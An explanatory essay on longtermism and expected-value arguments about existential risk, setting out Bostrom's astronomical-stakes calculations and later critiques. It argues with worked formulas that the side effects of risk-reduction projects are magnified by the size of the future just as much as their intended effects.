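# Why astronomical stakes magnify unintended effects as much as intended ones

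## The argument from the size of the future

The argument from the size of the future concerns where people who want to do good should put their money and effort. It holds that because humanity's future could contain an enormous number of lives, a very small reduction in the chance of losing that future is worth more than almost any benefit to people alive today. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) and *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). Other philosophers have since used it to support longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the far future are the most important consideration, or among the most important, in deciding what to do. One objection is that work to lower the risk of catastrophe by one route may inadvertently raise it by another, and a large future then magnifies the harm as well as the good.

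### Expected value and existential catastrophe

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, explain it with a lottery ticket. A ticket with a 1% chance of winning £300 has an expected value of 0.01 × £300, or £3. This figure is only a way of comparing the ticket with other uses of the money, since the ticket pays either £300 or nothing. The same formula applies to lives, so a 1% chance of saving 300 people counts as much as saving three people for certain.

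An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of most of the value the future could have had. Such a loss can happen even if somebody or something survives. Bostrom gives the example of a rich, technically advanced civilisation of machines that have no conscious experience, so nobody is there to enjoy the wealth.

The weaker form of longtermism, found in the publisher's description of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), is the view that having a good influence on the long-term future is "one of the key moral priorities of our time". Strong longtermism, which Greaves and colleagues defend, is the claim that in many situations the effect on the long-term future is the most important feature of what we do. For them, the long term begins about a hundred years from now.

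### Safety before speed

Bostrom's first paper discusses delay before catastrophe. While we delay settling space, the energy of stars goes unused. Bostrom supposes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, contains 10¹³ stars (a one followed by thirteen zeros). He uses other writers' estimates that a computer around one star could perform 10⁴² operations a second and that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷. Each star could then run 10²⁵ simulated minds, and the supercluster 10³⁸. A century's delay in settling it therefore means about 10³⁸ fewer lives. He converts this to 10²⁹ lives a second, which is a little high: a century has about 3 × 10⁹ seconds, so the figure should be about 3 × 10²⁸. For readers who doubt that software could have a mind, he counts biological people instead, ten billion to a star, and still finds a loss of more than 10¹³ lives a second.

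Bostrom argues that this is a reason to prioritize safety over speed, though it may seem to favour developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, while anything people do today would change the date of settlement by only years or decades. Delay would therefore lose a tiny fraction of the total value, whereas an existential catastrophe would lose nearly all of it. He calculates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years, because ten million years is one per cent of a billion. In his view, utilitarians, who judge actions by the total well-being they produce, should always put safety ahead of speed. He makes an exception for people who care only about those who exist now or will exist anyway. They have some reason to hurry, because people now alive will die of old age if the technology comes late.

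Later writers often use the phrase "astronomical waste" to mean the loss of the whole future. The entry *Astronomical waste* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in effective philanthropy, notes this usage and suggests the term "astronomical stakes" for that loss. The stakes are the value that would be lost in an existential catastrophe, usually counted in future lives.

### The central sum

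The 2013 paper puts a deliberately low number on the stakes. Suppose the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people throughout. That makes 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each, without any space travel or any minds in computers. Now suppose that somebody reduces the chance of existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point. One percentage point is 10⁻², a millionth of it is 10⁻⁸, and so:

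10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

That is a hundred million lives in expectation, or, as Bostrom puts it, a hundred times the value of a million lives. Nobody could measure a change in risk that small.

Strictly, 10¹⁶ is the number of lives that could exist if things go well, and an expected value ought to discount it by the chance that they do. Bostrom can afford the shortcut because he regards much larger futures as possible, and even a slight chance of one of them pushes the expected number back above 10¹⁶. For biological humans spread across the reachable universe he gives a lower bound of 10³⁴ years of life. For minds running on computers he gives 10⁵⁴. The inputs in his notes do reproduce this second figure, near enough: they imply about 10¹⁹ stars, each running 10²⁵ minds for five billion years, which comes to 5 × 10⁵³. (He also states it as 10⁷¹ computer operations. That does not fit,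 since the same inputs give about 10⁷⁸, but nothing depends on it.)

He makes a more consequential error in a calculation based on the larger number. He converts 10⁵⁴ years into 10⁵² lives, allows only a 1% chance that the estimate is right, and calculates the value of reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰. The product is 10³⁰ lives, but the paper gives the figure as "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives", which is 10²⁰. The mistake understates his case by a factor of ten billion, and correcting it does not change his conclusion.

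Bostrom uses these sums to derive a rule of thumb he calls maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He states the moral assumptions this requires: lives usually have significant positive value, two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and a life counts the same whenever it happens and whether or not the person already exists. Someone who sees no loss in a happy person never being born rejects the last assumption, and so will not count human extinction as a loss of 10¹⁶ lives.

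### How many future people to expect

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) apply the discounting that Bostrom's first calculation omits. They first estimate how long humanity might last. Our species' record so far suggests at least 87,000 more years before extinction from natural causes, comparison with other mammals suggests about a million years, and the Earth should remain habitable for about a billion. For population, they start from a United Nations projection that it will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. They then take six scenarios from Newberry, in which the number of future lives is the duration multiplied by the number of lives each century can support.

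| Scenario | Centuries | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth only, lasting as long as a typical mammal species | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| Earth only, with digital minds | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| Solar System, with digital minds | 10⁷ | 10²³ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way, with digital minds | 10¹¹ | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

When scenarios differ this much in size, the largest one that a person takes even slightly seriously determines the average number of future people. A 50% chance that there will be no future people only halves the average. A 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10³² people to it, and it then hardly matters how one divides the remaining 99.99% among the smaller futures.

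Greaves and MacAskill conclude that any reasonable estimate of the expected number of future people is at least 10²⁴. They recognize that readers might distrust a number that comes almost entirely from remote possibilities, so they also use two smaller estimates. Their low estimate, 10¹⁸, corresponds to a one-in-a-billion chance of settling the Solar System. Their restricted estimate, 10¹⁴, excludes digital minds and space settlement. Greaves and colleagues also reach 10¹⁴ by assuming a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts the full billion years, with ten billion people living in each century.

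Bostrom's 10⁻⁸ reduction in risk is worth a million lives on the restricted estimate and 10¹⁶ on the main one. To test whether such reductions are cost-effective, Greaves and MacAskill compare several efforts with insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They put the risk of extinction from a pandemic in the next hundred years at about 1 in 22,000 and assume that spending $250 billion on health systems would cut that risk by one per cent of its current level. Each $100 then saves 200 million lives on the main estimate, 200 on the low estimate and 0.02 on the restricted one. Bednets therefore save slightly more lives per $100 on the restricted estimate and far fewer on the other two. On their figures, work on risks from AI saves even more lives per $100 than pandemic spending, and they conclude that the comparisons together establish strong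 longtermism.

The calculations would fail if the effects of present actions faded over time, as most effects seem to. Greaves and MacAskill answer with persistent states, which are conditions of the world that tend to last once they begin. Extinction is the clearest example, and humanity's survival is another, though it is less likely to last. An action that shifts the odds between two such states needs to make a difference only once, when the world settles into one or the other, rather than keep influencing events for a million years.

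### Simple and complex cluelessness

An action also needs to push the future in the right direction, and some philosophers doubt that anyone can tell whether it will. This doubt is called cluelessness. James Lenman made an influential case for it in 2000, as an objection to judging actions by their consequences. Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), distinguishes a harmless version from a serious one.

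Greaves gives the harmless example of helping an old lady across the road. The help delays both people by a few seconds, and they go on to delay others. Sooner or later the delay reaches a couple who conceive a child that day, and a few seconds' difference almost certainly means a different child. Everything that child and its descendants do is then a consequence of the help, and one of those descendants might be a murderous dictator in the 22nd century. Greaves shows that the good and bad unforeseen effects will not cancel out. If each effect adds or subtracts a fixed amount at random, the typical size of the total grows with the square root of the number of effects.

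The unforeseeable effects do cancel in *expected* value. For every story in which helping produces the dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which walking past produces him. The two stories therefore get equal probabilities, and their contributions to the comparison sum to zero. This is called simple cluelessness, and in such cases we can choose based on the foreseeable effects alone.

Greaves illustrates the serious version of the problem with malaria nets. A net that saves a child adds one person to the population for perhaps sixty years, and later that person's children. Lower child mortality also changes how many children families have, by an amount that is hard to estimate. If the population ends up larger, that could be good or bad for everyone else, and the effect could exceed the benefit to the child. These possibilities do not mirror each other, because the arguments that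 the world has too many people differ from the arguments that it has too few and rest on different evidence. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness, which means having reasons to expect large long-run effects in both directions and no clear way to weigh them. No principle of reasoning permits us to treat the two directions as equally likely and then ignore them. She tentatively suggests that a rational person in this position holds a set of probability assignments, and that which action has the higher expected value depends on the assignment used.

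*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a short reply, argues that her division fails and that even the simple cases are more troubling than she allows. By contrast, Chappell (2023), in *The Cluelessness Objection*, argues that the sceptic must show how complex cluelessness should change the estimate that saving a child is worth one life saved, and that the estimate stands until then. He also notes that longtermists regard work on existential risk as an exception to the problem, because they think its long-run expected value is reliably positive. Greaves and MacAskill briefly defend that exception, writing that despite the severe uncertainties it would be "overly pessimistic to insist that success is no more likely than counterproductivity".

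### What the sum leaves out

That sentence is about which result is more likely. It doesn't give the size of either, which the calculations need. Bostrom words his own calculation carefully. His 2013 abstract refers to reductions in *net* existential risk, and if the total chance of catastrophe falls by 10⁻⁸, then on his assumptions the expected gain is a hundred million lives. But people can't fund a reduction in net risk directly. They fund a sky survey, a stronger health system or a research group, and usually estimate its benefit by how much it would reduce the danger it targets. The pandemic estimate has this form. It counts a one per cent reduction in pandemic risk from $250 billion of health spending, but leaves out any other effect that spending might have on the chance of catastrophe.

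Bostrom recognised that well-meant projects can also raise existential risk. He remarks that saving a billion lives would almost certainly change existential risk, up or down, by enough to outweigh the billion lives. Later in the paper he warns that alarm about speculative dangers could become an excuse for aggression or for oppressive security bureaucracies, and that clumsy attempts at precaution could easily raise existential risk on balance. The arithmetic includes neither point. When someone multiplies 10¹⁶ lives by 10⁻⁸ to show what a project is worth, the 10⁻⁸ is normally the fall in the probability of catastrophe that the project's backers hope to bring about. The calculation omits any rise in that probability that the project causes in other ways, although at the same rate each rise of 10⁻⁸ would be equivalent to losing a hundred million lives.

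## Why the size of the future cancels out when effects are compared

Suppose that the probability of an existential catastrophe is p if nobody carries out a certain project. The project's backers expect it to lower that probability by b, the intended effect. Through other routes it raises the probability by h, the side effect. The stakes, V, are the difference in value between a future without a catastrophe and a future with one. If we count the future with a catastrophe as zero, the world has an expected value of (1 − p)V without the project and (1 − p + b − h)V with it. The project's long-run value is the second figure minus the first:

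V(1 − p + b − h) − V(1 − p) = V(b − h)

The starting risk p drops out, leaving the net shift, b − h, multiplied by the stakes, V. Because V multiplies both effects, it doesn't change the sign of the result as long as it is positive. The project does more good than harm in the long run if b is larger than h. If h is positive, this means b/h must exceed 1. If h is zero or negative, because the other routes leave the risk unchanged or lower it further, any positive b is enough.

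Both b and h are changes in the *total* probability of catastrophe, which isn't always the figure people quote. For example, a health programme might have a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a pandemic that would kill everyone, while other dangers have a 20% chance of killing everyone anyway. If those dangers are independent of the pandemic, the programme lowers the total probability by only 0.8 in a million.

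### A worked example

With Bostrom's V of 10¹⁶ lives and his b of 10⁻⁸, the intended effect alone is worth a hundred million lives. If the side effect is 0.8 × 10⁻⁸, the net shift is 0.2 × 10⁻⁸ and the project gains twenty million lives. If the side effect is 1.2 × 10⁻⁸, the project loses twenty million lives. If V is instead 10²⁴, the main estimate that Greaves and MacAskill use, the project gains 2 × 10¹⁵ lives in the first case and loses as many in the second. Both totals grow by a factor of a hundred million, but neither changes sign.

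The ratio b/h determines the sign of a project's net value, and the difference b − h, multiplied by V, determines its size. The first project above has a ratio of 1.25. A project with a b of 10⁻⁴ and an h of 0.8 × 10⁻⁴ has the same ratio but is worth ten thousand times as much. A project with a b of 10⁻⁸ and an h of 10⁻¹² has a ratio of ten thousand but is worth only about five times as much as the first, because b − h cannot exceed b, however small h is.

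The stakes also drop out when someone compares two projects by their long-run value:

V(b₁ − h₁) / V(b₂ − h₂) = (b₁ − h₁) / (b₂ − h₂)

If both net shifts are positive, this quotient is how many times better the first project is than the second. If either is negative, the quotient is misleading, and it is simpler to check which net shift is higher, which also doesn't require V. A donor with a fixed sum would compare the net shifts it could buy. The comparison applies to any project that affects the chance of catastrophe, including projects with quite different aims. The writer Brian Tomasik doubts that charities differ by astronomical factors, partly because everything we do now may affect the whole far future.

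The derivation removes one argument for work on catastrophe risk, which infers the value of a particular project from the size of the future without estimating h. It does not show that such work is useless or harmful, and it gives no reason to think that h is large. A project with no side effects on the risk is still worth the full hundred million lives, and one with favourable side effects is worth more.

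The many-gods reply to Pascal's wager has a similar structure. Blaise Pascal argued that, because the reward in heaven is infinite, even a modest chance that God exists makes it worth living as a believer. The reply is that there might instead be a god who punishes those believers and rewards somebody else, so both options carry a chance of infinite reward. Pascal's case is harder than the present one because half of an infinite reward is still infinite, so even someone who thinks one god much likelier than another can't rank the options by expected value. Here V is finite, so a net shift of 0.2 × 10⁻⁸ is a definite gain. People can also gather evidence about b and h, while it is hard to see what would count as evidence about the preferences of rival gods.

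### What the size of the future still decides

V does matter when the long-run value of a project has to compete with something in the present. Let C be the near-term cost, in lives. These could be lives that the project itself costs, or lives that its budget would have saved elsewhere. The project is worth its cost if V(b − h) is greater than C, which is the same as:

b − h > C/V

Greaves and MacAskill put the cost of saving a life with bednets at $4,000, so a $4 million budget could save 1,000 lives, and C is 1,000. With V at 10¹⁶, the threshold C/V is 10⁻¹³. A net shift of 10⁻⁸ exceeds this threshold by a factor of 100,000, and a net shift of 0.2 × 10⁻⁸ exceeds it by a factor of 20,000. Bostrom's argument was made for this comparison. If a project really does lower the total risk by a known amount, a large V makes it worth a great deal of present sacrifice.

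The threshold applies equally to harm. Suppose that an ordinary charity saves a thousand lives this year but indirectly raises the probability of catastrophe by 2 × 10⁻¹³. On these figures, the added risk means two thousand expected deaths, so the charity does more harm than good. If V is 10²⁴, the threshold falls to 10⁻²¹, and a rise in risk a hundred million times smaller than the previous threshold is enough to cancel the thousand lives. Larger stakes therefore make smaller side effects large enough to matter, for projects of every kind. Nobody can estimate a charity's effect on the probability of human extinction to within one part in ten trillion, let alone to within 10⁻²¹. Accepting a very large V therefore means accepting that most of an action's value depends on effects too small for anyone to measure.

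When V is large, the present has almost no effect on whether a project aimed at preventing catastrophe is worthwhile. The project breaks even when its side effect equals b − C/V. With the figures above, that is 0.99999 × 10⁻⁸, compared with 10⁻⁸ if the project cost nothing, and raising V moves it even closer to b. The size of the future is therefore a good reply to the objection that the money could have bought bednets, but it doesn't address the objection that the project might raise the risk.

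### Harms that stay in the present

The cancellation depends on V multiplying both effects, which it doesn't do if the harm is confined to the near term. Suppose a project lowers the risk by 10⁻⁸ and its only bad consequence is a thousand deaths this year. The total is Vb − C, or 10⁸ − 1,000, which is positive, in the project's favour, because the future is so large. With these numbers, the total would still be positive if the project caused a million deaths this year.

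However, putting a harm in this category requires some confidence. A thousand deaths count as a purely near-term harm only if their effect on the probability of catastrophe is well below C/V, which is 10⁻¹³ here. A project that kills a thousand people might also discredit a field of research or set two governments against each other. If either consequence raises the risk of catastrophe by even 10⁻¹², the expected loss from that increase is 10,000 lives, ten times the number the project killed directly.

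Much of the literature leaves out both kinds of harm. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney (2022) builds two models to test whether the far future is too unpredictable for longtermists to rely on. He assumes that longtermists and their empirical critics disagree mainly about whether anyone can predictably improve the far future, and says explicitly that the disagreement is not about harmful side effects. That is reasonable for his question, but it means that any longtermist project his models favour already has a positive net shift.

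### Catastrophes that destroy different amounts

The derivation gave every existential catastrophe the same V, but one that leaves survivors may destroy only part of it. Let s be the share of V that a given catastrophe destroys. The long-run value of a project is then a weighted sum over the types of catastrophe it affects:

V × [s₁(b₁ − h₁) + s₂(b₂ − h₂) + …]

V still factors out, so it doesn't affect the sign of the project's expected value. The change in the total probability of catastrophe no longer determines the sign either. Suppose a project lowers the chance of extinction, which destroys all the value, by 10⁻⁸, and raises the chance of a permanent dictatorship that destroys 60% of it by 1.2 × 10⁻⁸. The probability of an existential catastrophe rises by 0.2 × 10⁻⁸. Expected value also rises, because the added risk of dictatorship reduces it by 0.6 × 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ × V, or 0.72 × 10⁻⁸ ×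 V, while the lower risk of extinction increases it by 10⁻⁸ × V. The project is therefore worth 0.28 × 10⁻⁸ × V, or 28 million lives if V is 10¹⁶.

Some lasting harms are too small to count as catastrophes. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper that argues against Bostrom's maxipok rule, gives the example of governments deciding whether to form a strong world government. This would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to 0%, but it would also lock in a more authoritarian and less diverse society, which would lower the value of civilisation at all future times by 5%. Under maxipok, only the probability of avoiding catastrophe matters, so forming the world government is the right choice.

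The paper splits the value of any action into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if no catastrophe happens, with the subscript x for the action and b for the baseline in which nobody acts (this b has nothing to do with the intended effect):

(Pₓ − P_b)K_b + Pₓ(Kₓ − K_b)

The first part is the gain from making catastrophe less likely. If bioterrorism is the only risk, P rises from 0.99 to 1, which adds 0.01V. The second part is the change in how good a surviving future is. K falls from V to 0.95V, which subtracts 0.05V. Overall, the world government lowers expected value by 0.04V. V is again a common factor, but an analyst who recorded only changes in the probability of catastrophe would find an intended effect of one percentage point and no side effect, and would conclude that the world government brings a large gain.

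Bostrom's defence is that futures tend to be either very good or nearly worthless, which would leave little room for a permanent 5% loss. *Beyond Existential Risk* counters with the case of a single dictator in permanent control of the world, where the result could lie anywhere between the best and the worst possible, depending on what the dictator wanted. That seems right, so h ought to include lasting damage of any size, in proportion to the share of V it destroys. The different ways in which AI systems might come to control the future also need not be equally bad.

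### If the future has negative value

V is a difference between two futures and can be negative. If the people and animals of the far future would suffer more than they would flourish, their existence would be a loss on balance, and preventing extinction would bring that loss about. The formula still holds, with both effects reversed. With V at −10¹⁶, the project whose side effect was 0.8 × 10⁻⁸ costs twenty million lives' worth of value, and the project whose side effect was 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ gains as much. The sign of V is therefore one feature of the future that never cancels out. (A bad future can usually get worse, so V may be positive for some catastrophes and negative for others. In that case the weighted sum above needs shares with different signs.)

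Most calculations assume that V is positive. Greaves and MacAskill openly assume that future people will on average have lives of significantly positive welfare. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, examines what follows without that assumption. It cites evidence that the accuracy of political and economic experts' forecasts declines towards chance about five years out, and that population and climate projections rarely go beyond 2100 or so. It argues that if nobody can say anything about conditions in a million years, a rational person should treat a good future and an equally bad one as equally probable. The expected value of the far future would then be zero, and the stakes of an extinction would be roughly the number of people it would kill.

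If we count only the present population of about eight billion, Bostrom's reduction of 10⁻⁸ would save eighty lives instead of a hundred million. An increase of 10⁻⁸ would likewise cause eighty deaths, so the comparison of b with h would not change.

Poor forecasts probably don't justify valuing the future at exactly zero. Someone who can't predict who will win an election in ten years may still have some idea whether people will generally try to make their own lives go well. The reasons for optimism also differ in kind from the reasons for pessimism, which makes this a case of what Greaves calls complex cluelessness rather than one of even odds. The preprint also considers a weaker form of ignorance. Still, it shows how much of V depends on one assumption about average welfare, extended over hundreds of millions of years.

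### Effects in different centuries

The simple formula assumes that humanity faces the danger of catastrophe only once and receives the whole of V if it survives. But a catastrophe could happen in any century, and a project that makes this century safer leaves later dangers in place.

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) uses this point to criticise Bostrom's calculation. He separates period risk, the chance of catastrophe in a given century, from cumulative risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe over the whole span. With a constant period risk of r, the chance of surviving N centuries is (1 − r)ᴺ. Bostrom gets 10¹⁶ lives by assuming that humanity lasts a billion years, or ten million centuries. For humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting that long, the risk per century must be below about 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ (Thorstad's figure of 1.6 × 10⁻⁶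 is slightly off). Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15–20%, roughly a hundred thousand times higher. If risk stayed at 20% a century, Bostrom's scenario would contain 4 × 10⁹ expected lives, not 10¹⁶.

The paper *High risk, low reward*, also by Thorstad, sets out the underlying models. *High risk, low reward* begins with a Simple Model that it takes from the philosopher Toby Ord. Every century of human existence has the same value v, every century carries the same risk r, and every catastrophe is an extinction. The expected value of the future is then:

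v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% this comes to four centuries' worth of value. At 0.1% it comes to 999. Thorstad shows that lowering this century's risk by an absolute amount b, and leaving every later century alone, is worth bv/r. In Bostrom's scenario v is a billion lives. A reduction of 10⁻⁸ in this century's risk is therefore worth fifty lives if r is 20%. A near-term cost of a thousand lives would make that project a bad buy without any side effect at all. (He also applies the idea to an influential estimate of what it costs to save a year of life by spending $250 billion against biological threats. One version of the estimate was between 12.5 cents and $5. It rises to between $250 and $1,000 if total risk is 20% a century and the spending makes only this century safer. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100.)

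These corrections shrink V, often by many orders of magnitude. They don't change the comparison of b with h as long as both effects are on risk in the same century, because a rise of h in this century's risk lowers expected value by hv/r, and the factor v/r cancels just as V did.

Now suppose that the intended effect belongs to this century and the side effect to the next. A project lowers this century's risk by b and raises the following century's risk by h. The rise does damage only if humanity reaches the next century, which at 20% risk has a probability of 0.8. From there on, the Simple Model looks exactly as it does today, so the loss is 0.8 × hv/r. The long-run value of the project is:

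(v/r)(b − 0.8h)

The side effect cancels the intended effect, b, if its size is b/0.8, or 1.25 times b. Each further century of delay multiplies the side effect's weight by 0.8 again. A side effect that arrives ten centuries later has a weight of about 0.11, so it would have to be more than nine times as large as b to cancel b.

The discount looks substantial, but it depends on a future that is worth only four centuries. A catastrophe in the next century does everything that a catastrophe in this one does except destroy this century's value. When this century contains a fifth of everything we can expect, as it does here, that exception is worth having. It matters less in a larger future. *High risk, low reward* examines several models with larger futures. In one, the value of each century grows in line with its number, so that the tenth is worth ten times v. In another it grows with the square.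 In a third, which Thorstad calls the time of perils, the risk is high for a few centuries and then drops to a low level for good. Applying the same reasoning to each gives these weights for an equal rise in the next century's risk:

| Model | Expected future, in units of v | Weight of a rise next century |
|---|---|---|
| Constant value, 20% risk | 4 | 0.8 |
| Linear growth, 20% risk | 20 | 0.96 |
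| Quadratic growth, 20% risk | 180 | 0.996 |
| Constant value, 0.1% risk | 999 | 0.999 |
| Two centuries at 20%, then 0.1% | 641 | 0.999 |

The time of perils matters most here because Thorstad argues that people who think today's risk is high need an assumption like it if work on that risk is to have astronomical value. If risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries of human life. (His text once says 160, but his table and formula both give 16.) If the perilous period lasts fifty centuries, the same cut is worth only about a tenth of a century, because humanity will almost certainly not survive to the safe period. Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting a short time of perils weak, though he sets aside the argument that advanced AI would end it. But anyone who assumes a short one to keep the stakes high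 gains almost nothing by discounting next century's side effects, because their weight is within about 0.1% of 1.

Timing can also work against a project, and much more strongly. Suppose that the intended effect lasts for one century and the side effect is permanent. In the Simple Model, a small rise of h in the risk of *every* century costs about hv/r², while a reduction of b in this century alone is worth bv/r. The long-run value is therefore:

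(v/r)(b − h/r)

If the risk per century is r, a permanent side effect counts 1/r times as much as a temporary one of the same size, which is five times as much at a risk of 20% and a thousand times as much at 0.1%. Suppose a project lowers this century's risk by one in a million but permanently raises the risk per century by one in a hundred million. The project does twenty times as much good as harm at a risk of 20%, but ten times as much harm as good at 0.1%. The result changes because the future is longer when the risk is lower, so the permanent rise can do harm in more centuries.

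Here the size of the future decides the sign, so the cancellation fails. The original formula would still hold if b and h were defined as changes in the chance of obtaining the whole future, but h would then grow with the future's length. The cancellation can also fail in a project's favour, if its benefit is permanent and its side effect temporary. Thorstad doubts that people today can alter the risk in very distant centuries, and asks whether institutions founded now to reduce risk will have successors in a million years. If he is right, permanent side effects should be about as rare as permanent benefits, though something like a published discovery may outlast any institution.

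### Rules that ignore very small probabilities

The argument so far uses expected value, under which a tiny probability of an enormous loss can outweigh a certain loss of ordinary size. Tarsney finds that the case for longtermism looks robust if one simply maximises expected value, but that on some plausible views of the world it depends on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs. Someone who dislikes relying on such small probabilities might ignore any below some threshold.

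Such a rule can treat intended effects and side effects differently. People usually design a project to lower the risk through one route that they can describe and quantify, while side effects tend to be spread over many routes. Suppose that the threshold is one in a billion, and that a project lowers the risk by 10⁻⁸ through its intended route but raises it by 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ through each of twenty others. The twenty increases add up to 1.2 × 10⁻⁸, so with V at 10¹⁶ the project's expected net effect is a loss of twenty million lives. But each increase is below the threshold, so a person who applies the rule to one route at a time will ignore all twenty, count only the intended effect, and conclude that the project has an expected gain of a hundred million lives.

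The remedy is to add up the routes before applying the threshold. The side effect's total probability, 1.2 × 10⁻⁸, is then above the threshold, so it counts along with the intended effect. With a threshold of one in ten million, neither effect counts, and the choice depends on near-term costs and benefits.

The effect of a rule for ignoring small probabilities also depends on which probabilities it covers. If the chance of catastrophe is 20%, it is still almost exactly 20% after the project, so a rule about the probability of *outcomes* would not exclude anything. The small probability is the chance that this particular project makes the difference between catastrophe and survival. Whatever one thinks about the far future, a drawback of ignoring that chance is that it also means disregarding nearly all individual contributions to large problems, including most votes in large elections.

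### When the side effects are worst in the largest futures

In all of these cases V has been a single number. But possible futures range from small to very large, and we know at best an average. Multiplying the average V by the average net shift is correct only if the two are uncorrelated, meaning that the net shift doesn't tend to be higher or lower in worlds where the stakes are larger.

Suppose that there is a 90% chance that the future is small and a 10% chance that it is large. In the small case V is 1 and the project's net shift is +1. In the large case V is 100 and the net shift is −0.5. (For concreteness, let one unit of V be 10¹⁶ lives and one unit of net shift be 10⁻⁸, so that each unit of the result is a hundred million lives.) The expected value is:

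0.9 × 1 × (+1) + 0.1 × 100 × (−0.5) = 0.9 − 5 = −4.1

The project has an expected loss of 410 million lives. Multiplying the average V by the average net shift gives a gain instead. The average V is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100, or 10.9, and the average net shift is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.5, or +0.85. Their product is about +9.3, a gain of 930 million lives. Someone who calculated this way would be right that the project is likely to lower the risk and that it does so on average, but would get the sign of its expected value wrong.

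As with a permanent side effect, the sign of the expected value now depends on the size of the future. If the large future had a V of 10 instead of 100, the expected value would be 0.9 − 0.5, or +0.4. Above a V of 18, the expected value is negative, and a larger estimate of the large future makes the project look even worse.

The right average weights each possible future by its share of the expected stakes instead of by its probability alone. In the example, the large future has a probability of only 10% but accounts for 10 of the 10.9 units of expected V, so its weight is about 92%. The weighted net shift is −0.38, and multiplying it by 10.9 gives −4.1 again.

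There are reasons to expect some correlation of this kind, in one direction or the other. The largest futures need technology that can settle other stars or run minds on computers, and a project that speeds up technology as a side effect may be most dangerous in a world where such technology is within reach. But a future may also be large because the time of perils is short, and a project that helps humanity through that period might have its best effects in exactly that world. Thorstad raises a related problem with the estimate for biological threats. The estimate multiplies separate figures for the lives at stake, the number of catastrophes to expect, and the fraction of them that the spending would prevent. But a world with more catastrophes has fewer future lives, so he argues that the first two figures "must be modeled together".

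The problem is worst for the estimates that make the stakes largest. In the last section, biological humans had a 0.01% chance of filling the Milky Way. If the other 99.99% consists of futures confined to Earth with 10¹⁴ lives each, those futures together carry about 10⁻¹⁸ of the total weight. Even if an estimate of b or h were accurate for all of those futures, the sign of the project's expected value would depend almost entirely on the net shift in the Milky Way scenario, which the project's backers probably know least about.

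## General reasons to expect the intended effect to be larger or smaller than the side effects

Nobody has measured the intended effect, b, or the side effect, h, of most work on existential risk, so people rely on general arguments about which is likely to be larger. Some expect a project aimed at a danger to reduce that danger by more than it accidentally increases risk elsewhere. Others think large interventions in human affairs go wrong so often, or so unpredictably, that a project's aim is a poor guide to its overall effect. Such arguments can supply a starting estimate, to be revised with evidence about the particular project.

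### Aiming at a target

The simplest reason to expect b to exceed h is that people choose projects for their effect on the target. Someone who wants to prevent pandemics compares many proposals, drops those that seem useless, and changes a programme that isn't working. Nobody selects for side effects in this way, so they should be more like the effects of any other activity of the same size, some good and some bad, with no special reason to be large.

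Tarsney relies on similar reasoning to estimate how much $1 million can raise humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years. He supposes that if humanity devoted all its time and resources to this goal for the whole period, it would raise the chance by at least one percentage point. Five billion people working 2,000 hours a year would put in 10¹⁶ hours over that time. A million dollars buys about 20,000 hours, or 2 × 10⁻¹² of the total, and the same fraction of one percentage point is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He considers this estimate far too pessimistic, because early work should achieve more than late work and each extra unit of effort tends to add less than the one before.

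Even if a thousand years of effort would raise the chance of survival, the first million dollars spent could lower it. Over a thousand years, people would try many things, notice which ones failed and stop doing them. The first million dollars would be spent before most of that correction happened. If early work has more influence than later work, its mistakes also have more influence.

Correction also needs feedback. A shopkeeper who orders too much stock finds out within weeks, but an organisation that works to prevent human extinction cannot compare extinction rates with and without its programme. It has to track a proxy, such as the number of treaties signed or papers published. Choosing and adjusting projects will improve the proxy, but will reduce the risk of extinction only to the extent that the risk falls as the proxy improves. The argument from aiming is therefore much stronger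 for projects whose results somebody can check.

### Short arguments and long ones

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2013) offers a different reason to trust intended effects in *Beware brittle arguments*, which discusses broad trends such as economic growth. The argument for growth is simply that it often improves people's lives. The arguments against it are less direct. For example, growth might lead people to eat more meat or cause more accidents. Christiano thinks such counterarguments are usually weak, because each requires several uncertain claims to all be true and focuses on one drawback while ignoring the wider benefits. He adds that good developments often promote one another, so the effect of any single improvement should be close to the average effect of improvements.

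Suppose that each step in an argument has an 80% chance of being right, given that the earlier steps are. A four-step argument then has a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of being right. If a direct, one-step benefit and a four-step harm would be equally large, the expected benefit is about twice the expected harm.

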